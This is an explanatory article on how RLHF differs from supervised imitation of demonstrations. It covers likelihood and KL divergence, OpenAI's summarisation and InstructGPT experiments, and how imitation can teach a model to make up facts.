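# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus imitation of human demonstrations: what a learned reward corrects in maximum likelihood training

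## What is the difference between imitating demonstrations and optimising a learned reward?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to turn a general text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes summaries or follows instructions. In SFT, people write answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, most of them generated by a model, and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and training then makes the original model more likely to produce answers that score well. The leading chatbots have generally been trained with both, starting with SFT.

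A demonstration is an answer written for a model to imitate, and a comparison is a judgement that one of two answers is better. A reward model learns from comparisons to score answers.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

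Models acquire these probabilities in pretraining, when developers adjust a model's parameters on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, so that the token that really came next gets more probability. The resulting model has learned many facts but is poor at using them to respond to requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Asked for the capital of France, such a model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web.

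OpenAI's paying customers had the same problem with GPT-3. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3 could respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same kind. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task the user has in mind.

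### Maximum likelihood and KL divergence

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the demonstration that answers it, $y_t$ for the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, which depend on its parameters $\theta$. The log-likelihood of the demonstration is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

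Maximum likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average of this sum over all the demonstrations. The sum is at most zero, which it reaches only if the model gives every demonstrated token a probability of 1. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. They contribute −0.11, −0.69 and −4.61, so most of the possible improvement is in the last token. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, because the model doesn't need to predict the user's questions. The procedure is closely related to behaviour cloning in robotics. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to explain why SFT depends so heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

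The other piece of mathematics that the subject needs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose people answer a prompt with A or B equally often, while a model answers A 99% of the time and B 1%. The divergence is about 1.61 with people as $P$ and the model as $Q$, and about 0.64 with the two swapped. The formula averages over the answers $P$ produces, so B has half the weight in the first case and only 1% in the second.

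Maximising the expected log-likelihood of human answers is equivalent to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})$, because the sum of the two quantities does not depend on the model. RLHF, by contrast, puts the model first in the divergence, and penalises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{earlier model})$ to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself during training.

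### One post through the training sequence

Summarisation was the clearest early test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models built like GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts, to which people often add their own short "TL;DR". In one post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the woman at a festival, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim.

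His own TL;DR is the demonstration. In it he describes the date as his first after three years in a relationship, calls himself terrified and asks his two questions. If the post is in the training set, SFT raises the probability of those words, token by token. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts with such summaries and held back about 5% of them for validation. For the beach post, their SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters generated a summary about a date with a girl he had met a few days before, followed by much the same questions.

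The researchers then sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model, the SFT model and the original poster, and paid labellers to compare two at a time and choose the better one. A labeller might see the man's TL;DR beside the SFT model's summary and decide which better conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it.

The reward model begins as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training on the comparisons raises that number for summaries that labellers chose and lowers it for those they rejected. The trained model can then score a summary of the beach post that no labeller has seen. This is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more judgements than people could supply. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports one million rounds.

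In each round, the model generates a summary, the reward model scores it as a whole, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, the SFT model, which is called the reference model in this role. After this training, the model's summary of the beach post mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the wish for tips, and the mix of nerves and excitement. It also ends with an unnecessary "Thanks!", but it is the only one of the three summaries that makes clear the man has never been on a date before. The man's own summary is unclear on this, since he had a girlfriend for three years but, by his account, never actually dated. The researchers chose the post because it is short, so it illustrates how the method works but is not evidence that it works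 well.

SFT trains the model on text that somebody else wrote, whereas RLHF trains it on text sampled from the model itself during training, which researchers call on-policy. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model on each token, while RLHF adjusts the whole response and also exposes the model to the kinds of answer it should avoid. Demonstrations don't provide this because they contain no bad answers labelled as bad.

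The same sequence produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's first general instruction-following models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers at a time. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

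According to Lambert, developers in 2026 also use long stretches of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and some train several specialist models and then distil them into one. SFT on demonstrations remains the usual first step, but other models now write most of the demonstrations. For example, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, largely synthetic.

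### What Stiennon and colleagues claimed in 2020

If SFT on good examples already gives a usable summariser, the rest of the pipeline needs a justification. Stiennon and colleagues argued in their introduction that fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of human-written text, whereas the goal is summaries that people judge to be good. The researchers called this gap a misalignment and gave three causes for it.

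The likelihood objective does not distinguish between important errors, such as making up a fact, and unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the one in the demonstration. It also rewards the model for placing probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. A model trained only on human text must continue its own text when it generates, and this shift in distribution can make its output worse. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "usually, we don't want our models to imitate humans". It also warned that a model trained to predict what a person would say may make up facts when it is unsure, a concern that later became a separate argument.

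"Misalignment" here means only a mismatch between the quantity that training maximises and the result that the developers want. It does not imply that the model has aims of its own or is deceptive. Stiennon and colleagues had longer-term dangers in mind too, and remarked that a system which imitates human driving may be much less safe than one which optimises for what people prefer in a driver. But they thought their own summarisers' mistakes were fairly harmless and easy to spot.

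The meaning of "misaligned" also shifted a little between papers. For Ouyang and colleagues, the misaligned objective is predicting the next token of a web page, which differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise traced GPT-3's untruthful and toxic outputs in part to next-word prediction on web text. In that sense, SFT already corrects part of the problem, because it replaces web pages with good answers. The stronger claim from 2020, that the objective remains wrong even when every training text is a human answer to the task at hand, is the one in dispute.

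The word "aligned" also has a limited meaning when applied to a model trained on a learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### From backflips to summaries

Learning from comparisons began with tasks other than language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used simulated robots and Atari games. Earlier researchers had tried learning from human ratings on simpler problems, and this paper scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained to maximise the model's predicted reward, and people needed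 to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that writing a reward function for a backflip by hand took the researchers two hours. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score each one consistently.

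They wanted a method that, unlike imitation, would work for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. For example, nobody can show a one-legged robot how to move its joints.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four samples, and a KL penalty kept the model close to ordinary language. Making story continuations more cheerful or more descriptive took only 5,000 such choices. Summarisation took 60,000, and the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. The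 researchers found this worrying and suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On the Reddit task, the researchers' own choices matched the labellers' only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

In 2020, partly to fix problems with the earlier work, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, gathered comparisons in big batches instead of continuously, and trained and monitored their labellers closely, until labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Labellers again preferred the model's summaries to the human ones, and this time the researchers had better reason to trust their judgments.

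That success is harder to explain than the backflip. Anyone who can judge a summary of the beach post can also write one, so the 2017 argument that people can recognise what they cannot demonstrate does not obviously apply. A choice between two summaries also carries at most one bit of information. The choices in all 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would fit into about eight kilobytes, whereas the demonstrations in their training set contain at least 2.8 million tokens.

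In *On learning to summarize*, written soon after the paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the method combines two nearly unrelated ideas, preference data and reinforcement learning, and that the three causes do not show that both are needed. In his view, careless labelling is as much a problem as careless demonstrations, any method that tunes on a model's own samples can deal with the shift in distribution, and labellers could simply mark the bad tokens. The preference result did not impress him either, since people will naturally prefer a model trained on what they like. Poor demonstrations may also explain that result, because the imitation model learned from TL;DRs that Reddit users had written quickly, and Stiennon and colleagues never trained one on an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations, for reasons of cost.

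So the gain may have come from better data. Or human judgements of the model's own text may provide information that a written answer cannot, however good the writer. Why would a model learn more from a reward based on human judgements than from answers the same people could have written?

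## Why does a high likelihood not mean high quality?

The likelihood of a demonstration measures how well a model predicts what a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons why this can be a poor guide to the quality of the model's own answers. First, likelihood training weighs errors by their probability rather than by the harm they do. This matters only while the model predicts people imperfectly. Second, it teaches the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones, which even a model that predicted people perfectly would do.

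### Errors that cost the same

Suppose a news report says that a company is shedding 300 jobs, and the demonstration is "The company cut 300 jobs". Treat each word as one token. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. If the model splits its probability evenly between "cut" and "axed", the loss at that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. The loss at "300" is also 0.69 nats if the model splits its probability evenly between "300" and "500". A reader would hardly notice "axed" in place of "cut", but "500" in place of "300" would make the sentence false. The loss is the same because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token, whether the other half went to "500", "301" or "purple".

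A model that fitted the writers perfectly would make neither error. Every careful writer who has read the report writes "300", so the model would give "300" all the probability. But writers differ over "cut" and "axed". If half use each word, the correct probability for each is one half, and training cannot remove the 0.69 nats of loss.

A high likelihood may not mean high quality when a model is still some way from a perfect fit, because training lowers the loss wherever that is easiest. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' training set had 24 to 48 tokens. In a 35-token summary, predicting the wording better by 0.02 nats per token raises the log-likelihood by 0.7 nats, as much as settling on the right number of jobs. Because wording affects the loss at every token and the number of jobs at only one, a model can improve its likelihood a good deal and remain just as unreliable about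 the facts.

In principle, a model can have a high likelihood even when almost all its samples are bad. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) considered mixing an excellent image model with one that produces only noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture still gives every image at least 1% of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The log-likelihoods of different models can be thousands of nats apart even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture could score higher than most other models. The effect is less extreme for text. A loss of 4.61 nats is 0.13 per token for a 35-token summary, which a researcher would notice, but less than 0.005 per token for a thousand-token answer.

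Nobody would train such a mixture on purpose, but it shows what likelihood is good for. When the mixture has to complete part of a real image, it does almost as well as the excellent model, because the noise model would almost never have produced the visible part. A model with high likelihood predicts well how human work continues, which is valuable but does not guarantee good work when the model starts from nothing.

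Theis and colleagues also showed what an imperfect fit tends to look like by fitting a single round bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood stretched the bell across all the data, because it heavily penalizes giving any real data point almost no probability. As a result, much of the probability fell in regions with no data. Under two other objectives, the bell fitted one part of the data well and missed the rest. By analogy, a model too weak to keep several writers' styles apart may produce summaries that none of them would have written.

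### Faithful copies of poor demonstrations

If 30% of the writers are careless, a model that imitates them perfectly is careless 30% of the time, even though the KL divergence from people to model is zero. More demonstrations from the same writers, or a larger model, will only bring an imperfect model closer to that 30%.

Consider a model that is careless just 1% of the time, which makes it far better than the people it learned from. Counting only whether each answer is careful or careless, its divergence from the writers is

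$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.99} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 0.78 \text{ nats}$$

For a model that is careless 85% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.77. Maximum likelihood therefore slightly favours the much worse model, because the better one assigns almost no probability to answers that make up 30% of the data.

The prompt often reveals who is writing. On Reddit the same person wrote the post and its TL;DR, so an ideal imitator would presumably summarise each post as carefully or sloppily as it was written. The same problem is more visible in robotics. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes human demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot their turns, and notes that even perfect imitation reproduces these flaws. Some researchers regard this as part of the definition of imitation learning. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep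 Learning Era* (2025), an imitator is not generally intended to outperform the expert.

When Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labellers gave the human reference summaries an average score of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of the difference was due to length, but after adjusting for it, the opening sentences would still have scored slightly higher, at about 5.68. The researchers then looked at 20 comparisons in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. The references came from the "highlights" on the news sites, which often assume that the reader has already seen the headline. A model that imitated them perfectly would do no better than one that copied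 the article's first three sentences, and it would learn to add details that it could not have got from the article.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Their paper, *WebGPT*, divides models' false statements by whether the training objective encourages them. Imitative falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, are those the objective would encourage even with unlimited data and computing power. Non-imitative falsehoods come from a failure to achieve the objective. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This falsehood is imitative because many people have written the same thing, which makes it a good prediction of human text. Writing "500" where every writer would put "300" is a bad prediction, so that falsehood is non-imitative. The paper puts most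 fabrications in the non-imitative group, though imitation can also encourage fabrication when a model lacks the writer's knowledge.

If the distinction is right, making models larger should fix only non-imitative errors. One result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, fits this prediction. Larger GPT-3 models did not give a higher share of answers that were both true and informative, but larger WebGPT models did. However, WebGPT could look things up and also used a reward model to choose among its answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

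### Does likelihood agree with people's judgements?

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries that one model had written for the same post or article. They measured how often labellers preferred the summary that an SFT model gave the higher log probability, and compared this with other ways of choosing. Random guesses would match the labellers' choices 50% of the time. The log probabilities and reward scores below come from 6.7-billion-parameter models.

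| Source of the summaries | Higher log probability | Longer summary | Higher reward score | Another labeller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model, Reddit | 62% | 54% | 71% | 69% |
| 6.7B SFT model, Reddit | 54% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| 6.7B RLHF model, Reddit | 47% | 56% | 62% | 60% |
| 6.7B SFT model, news | 48% | 62% | 67% | 67% |

Log probability weakly predicted which Reddit summaries labellers preferred when the summaries came from SFT models, and did not predict their preferences when the summaries came from the RLHF model. Using a larger SFT model to compute log probability didn't reliably help. The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another, although it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of comparisons.

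Length explains part of this. Each extra token adds a negative number to a summary's total log probability, so longer summaries tend to score lower. On the Reddit posts, the shorter summary had the higher log probability at least 70% of the time, while labellers tended to prefer the longer one. Labellers also found the RLHF model's summaries harder to tell apart, agreeing with each other on only 60% of those pairs.

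Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested four chat models on pairs of answers that people had already compared. By total likelihood, the models ranked the preferred answer higher in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Measuring likelihood per token, which corrects for length, raised this to 53% or 54%. Length can therefore account for the results below chance, but correcting for it leaves agreement only slightly above chance. The researchers also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone. This barely improved the rankings, which isn't surprising, because the training data contained no information that the other answers were worse.

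These results count against likelihood as a measure of quality, but they are weaker evidence for RLHF than they may seem. All four chat models had already had some form of preference training, and they still ranked answers badly. A model can evidently produce answers that people like without consistently giving better answers a higher likelihood. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

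When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for InstructGPT, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch (one pass through the data), which means the model was assigning them a lower likelihood. They trained for 16 epochs, rather than stopping there as standard advice would suggest, because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. They then used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT model.

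A likely explanation is that repeated passes over the demonstrations concentrate a model's probability on the wordings it already rates as most likely. The loss on unseen demonstrations then rises, because writers sometimes choose words to which the model now assigns very low probability. The model's own answers can still improve, because it samples unlikely words less often.

Nakano and colleagues found something similar when they used human evaluations and reward scores to choose the number of epochs and the sampling method for their imitation model. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent weakness of imitation therefore comes from using likelihood to decide when to stop training. But both teams needed human judgements of the model's answers to choose better, so even their imitation models benefited from comparisons.

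### Filtering, weighting and sampling

Stiennon and colleagues removed many bad demonstrations before training the SFT models that they compared with RLHF, so their comparison bears on whether such filtering is enough. They started with a collection of about 3 million posts. Removing duplicates and unsuitable posts left 287,790, and they then discarded more than half of these because the summaries had faults, such as being too short, too long or too profane. Their reward model later gave the discarded summaries clearly lower scores on average.

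Developers can also give bad demonstrations less weight instead of removing them. If each careless demonstration counts for a tenth of a careful one, the ideal imitator is careless about 4% of the time instead of 30%. Either way, someone has to judge which demonstrations are good. Developers can do this well on a small scale, and small curated datasets can work surprisingly well. But filtering does little about the first problem, because "300" and "cut" still count the same even in a set of flawless summaries.

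Nostalgebraist objected that careless labelling is also a problem, but random carelessness does less damage in comparisons than in demonstrations. Suppose that 30% of labellers choose at random and the rest always pick the better of two summaries. The better one is chosen 85% of the time, so a reward model that learns these odds still gives it the higher score. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement rates did not make their reward model more accurate. But if most labellers make the same mistake, such as overrating long summaries, the reward model will learn it.

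To deal with the first problem, developers could put the seriousness of an error into the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, discuss an older technique of this kind called softmax margin. With two candidates, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(\Delta - c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right candidate minus its score for the wrong one, and $c$ is the cost of the wrong one. An even split means that $\Delta$ is zero. If "axed" has a cost of 0, the loss is the familiar 0.69. If "500" has a cost of 3, the loss is 3.05, and the model gains much more from getting the number right.

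Nobody could write down how serious every wrong word would be in every context. Changing 300 to 500 is serious in a report about redundancies but harmless in a figure of speech. A developer could ask people which errors matter, but that would mean learning from human judgements again. Reward models can learn some of these differences. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, which changes few words but reverses the meaning, their larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time.

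The cheapest remedy leaves training alone and changes how the model generates text. Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1. If careful and careless are the only two options, an imitator that is careless 30% of the time becomes careless 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and only 3% at 0.25. But if 60% of the writers are careless, a temperature of 0.5 raises the imitator's carelessness to 69%, and a temperature near 0 makes it careless almost always. Lowering the temperature would not improve GPT-3's answer about the mirror either, if the superstition is the most common reply.

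Good answers can be common as a group even when each one is rare. Suppose 70% of writers are careful and use a hundred different wordings equally often, while the other 30% are careless and use only three, also equally often. Each careful answer then has a probability of 0.7% and each careless one 10%, so the most probable single answer is careless. Models apply temperature to each token rather than to whole answers, so the outcome may be different, but not necessarily better.

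For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and used 0 for all their models in the final human evaluations because it worked best. For SFT models, lowering the temperature raised ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the human summary, more than increasing the model's size did. The advantage they reported for RLHF is therefore over imitation models that were already trained on filtered data and sampled at low temperature.

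### Can an imitator do better than the people it imitates?

Nakano and colleagues wrote that one would not expect people to prefer an imitator's answers to its demonstrators' more than half the time, but they allowed that it might manage this by being less noisy than they were. Later work has made that exception precise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered $k$ demonstrators, each equally likely to answer any given prompt. A perfect imitator $\hat{f}$ averages their distributions, so its expected quality $R$ is the average of theirs:

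$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model trained to imitate several demonstrators can never beat the best of them when sampled at a temperature of 1. At a low temperature, it behaves like a majority vote among the demonstrators, which can be right more often than any one of them.

The researchers tested this by training small language models to predict the moves in online chess games, without giving them the players' ratings. Two models, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote among them avoids most of the blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did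 not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, and they found that these players' moves were less varied. In their explanation, random mistakes may account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it always chose the most probable answer, but close to 20% of the time when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Choosing the most probable answer works because the experts make independent mistakes. About 20 of them answer any given question correctly, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer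 is the most common. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, and then this method fails.

They also describe two ways a model can surpass its demonstrators that do not depend on mistakes cancelling out. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography, a model that imitates the usual writers on each subject will know more than any one of those writers. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knew together. Both probably matter a great deal in pretraining on web text, where people choose what to write about. They should matter less when a company assigns prompts to contractors, who often have no special knowledge of the subject.

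Evidence is mixed on whether models trained by imitation can write better summaries than the human references. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the summaries of an SFT model with about 13 billion parameters to the human ones only 43% of the time, even at a temperature of 0. On news articles, Google's T5, fine-tuned on the reference summaries, scored 5.92 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the references, with summaries of almost the same length. T5 also copied far more from the articles than the references did, which probably helped it avoid adding outside information, as the references tended to do. Stiennon and colleagues' own SFT model for news scored 5.4, slightly below the references.

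A model trained by imitation can therefore outperform its demonstrators, but mostly by removing mistakes that few of them share. Zhang and colleagues are explicit that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Voting also cannot recover a good answer that is rare in the data. If nine writers in ten repeat the superstition about the mirror, lowering the temperature makes the tenth writer's answer even rarer. A labeller who compares the two answers can choose the true one, provided that the labeller knows the superstition is false.

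## Why can imitation teach a model to make up facts?

An accurate demonstration can still teach a model to make things up if its writer used a fact that the model hasn't learned. The model can copy the form of the answer, such as a plain statement with a date in it, but it cannot supply the right date, so it puts in a likely one. Many researchers call this fabrication a hallucination.

### Copying somebody who knows more

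*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include the fact that the expert knew. In this data, the expert opens each box half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize.

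The model now predicts the expert perfectly. But if the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Write $a$ for the chosen box and $\theta$ for the location of the prize:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

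In the upper line, the choice counts as evidence of where the prize is, which is correct only when the expert chooses. The notation $do(a)$ means that somebody made the choice without knowing $\theta$, so the choice is not evidence of the location. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a self-delusion. The mistake disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about language models the same year. Write $z$ for whatever the person knows and the model doesn't. The best possible imitator of that person gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

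$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P_{\text{person}}(y \mid x, z)$$

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) points out that sampling from this mixture is equivalent to guessing $z$ and then answering as a person who knew $z$ would. Such a person wouldn't hedge, so the model doesn't either. Better training only brings a model closer to this mixture, so Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, wherever their knowledge differs from the demonstrator's.

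The demonstrator and the model can also differ in skill. Somebody who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will use one too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse. Developers could try to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people leave much of what they know unstated. If the developers forget something, the model guesses, and its output doesn't show that anything was missing.

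John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made the argument better known. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* records his public lecture of 19 April 2023. According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. If a demonstration says that Star Wars is science fiction and the graph already contains that fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. But if a demonstration correctly names the spin-off film about Han Solo as "Solo" and the graph doesn't contain the film, the model learns to give a title even when the graph doesn't contain one.

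In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg sets out the argument that imitation can teach a model to make up facts when it must answer questions from memory. If a demonstration gives an answer the model doesn't know, the model may just memorise it, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. It may instead generalise and learn to answer questions without knowing the answers. The argument doesn't apply to summarising a document in the prompt, because the demonstrator and the model have the same text, or to fiction, where making things up is the task.

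### One hundred questions

Suppose users ask 100 factual questions. The demonstrators could answer all of them, but the model has learned only 60 of the answers. It was trained on similar questions with confident, correct answers, so it answers the other 40 in the same confident tone as the 60. If it chooses among ten equally plausible candidates for each of the 40, one of them correct, it will get about four right by chance and about 36 wrong.

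Maximum likelihood encourages this. If the model splits its probability evenly among the ten candidates, the right one gets 10% and the loss is 2.30 nats. If it moves half of its probability to "I don't know", the right answer gets 5% and the loss rises to 3.00 nats. Since the demonstrators always answer, training pushes the probability of "I don't know" towards zero.

One remedy is to include demonstrations in which the answer is "I don't know". The table shows how an ideal imitator would respond to the 100 questions, depending on when the demonstrators abstain.

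| Demonstrators write "I don't know" | Correct answers | False answers | Abstains but knows | Abstains and doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| On a random fifth of questions | 51.2 | 28.8 | 12 | 8 |
| On exactly the 40 the model doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| On 60 questions, because they know only 40 answers | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Random abstentions reduce the number of false answers, but 36% of the answers the model gives are still false. To lower that share, the demonstrators would have to abstain more often on questions the model can't answer than on questions it can. Their honest abstentions probably help a little, because obscure facts are hard for both people and models. But demonstrators who can look things up rarely need to abstain.

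In the last row, the demonstrators know less than the model. Assuming the model knows everything they know and can tell which questions they would answer, it withholds 20 correct answers because they would have abstained. Gao thought this reverse mismatch was generally less dangerous, though it wastes the model's abilities and may lead developers to underestimate them. The same model can be too confident in one subject and too cautious in another.

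The problem remains when another model writes the demonstrations, as is now usual. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up more facts, because they know less than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that they may copy ChatGPT in declining to answer questions they could have answered.

### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

To test the argument, researchers need to know which facts are new to a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. They used short questions drawn from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170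 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, and 36% of the questions met that criterion.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. Known facts were learned much faster than unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the dataset made little difference. After 50 epochs, the model had learned every fact in the training set and did worse on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well:

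$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up half the dataset therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. It also reduced accuracy on types of question not in the training set, though by less.

In these experiments, the model eventually learned the new facts it was trained on, which partly supports an objection that readers raised under Goldberg's essay. Schulman's picture treats the graph of facts as fixed, but fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's weights. Training on "Solo" should therefore teach the model that the film exists, leaving it nothing to make up. The objection is right about questions in the training set, but learning those facts doesn't fill other gaps in the model's knowledge. After 50 epochs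 on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. It had also become worse at questions it used to answer reliably, with 55.8% accuracy on the best-known facts, compared with 95.6% with early stopping.

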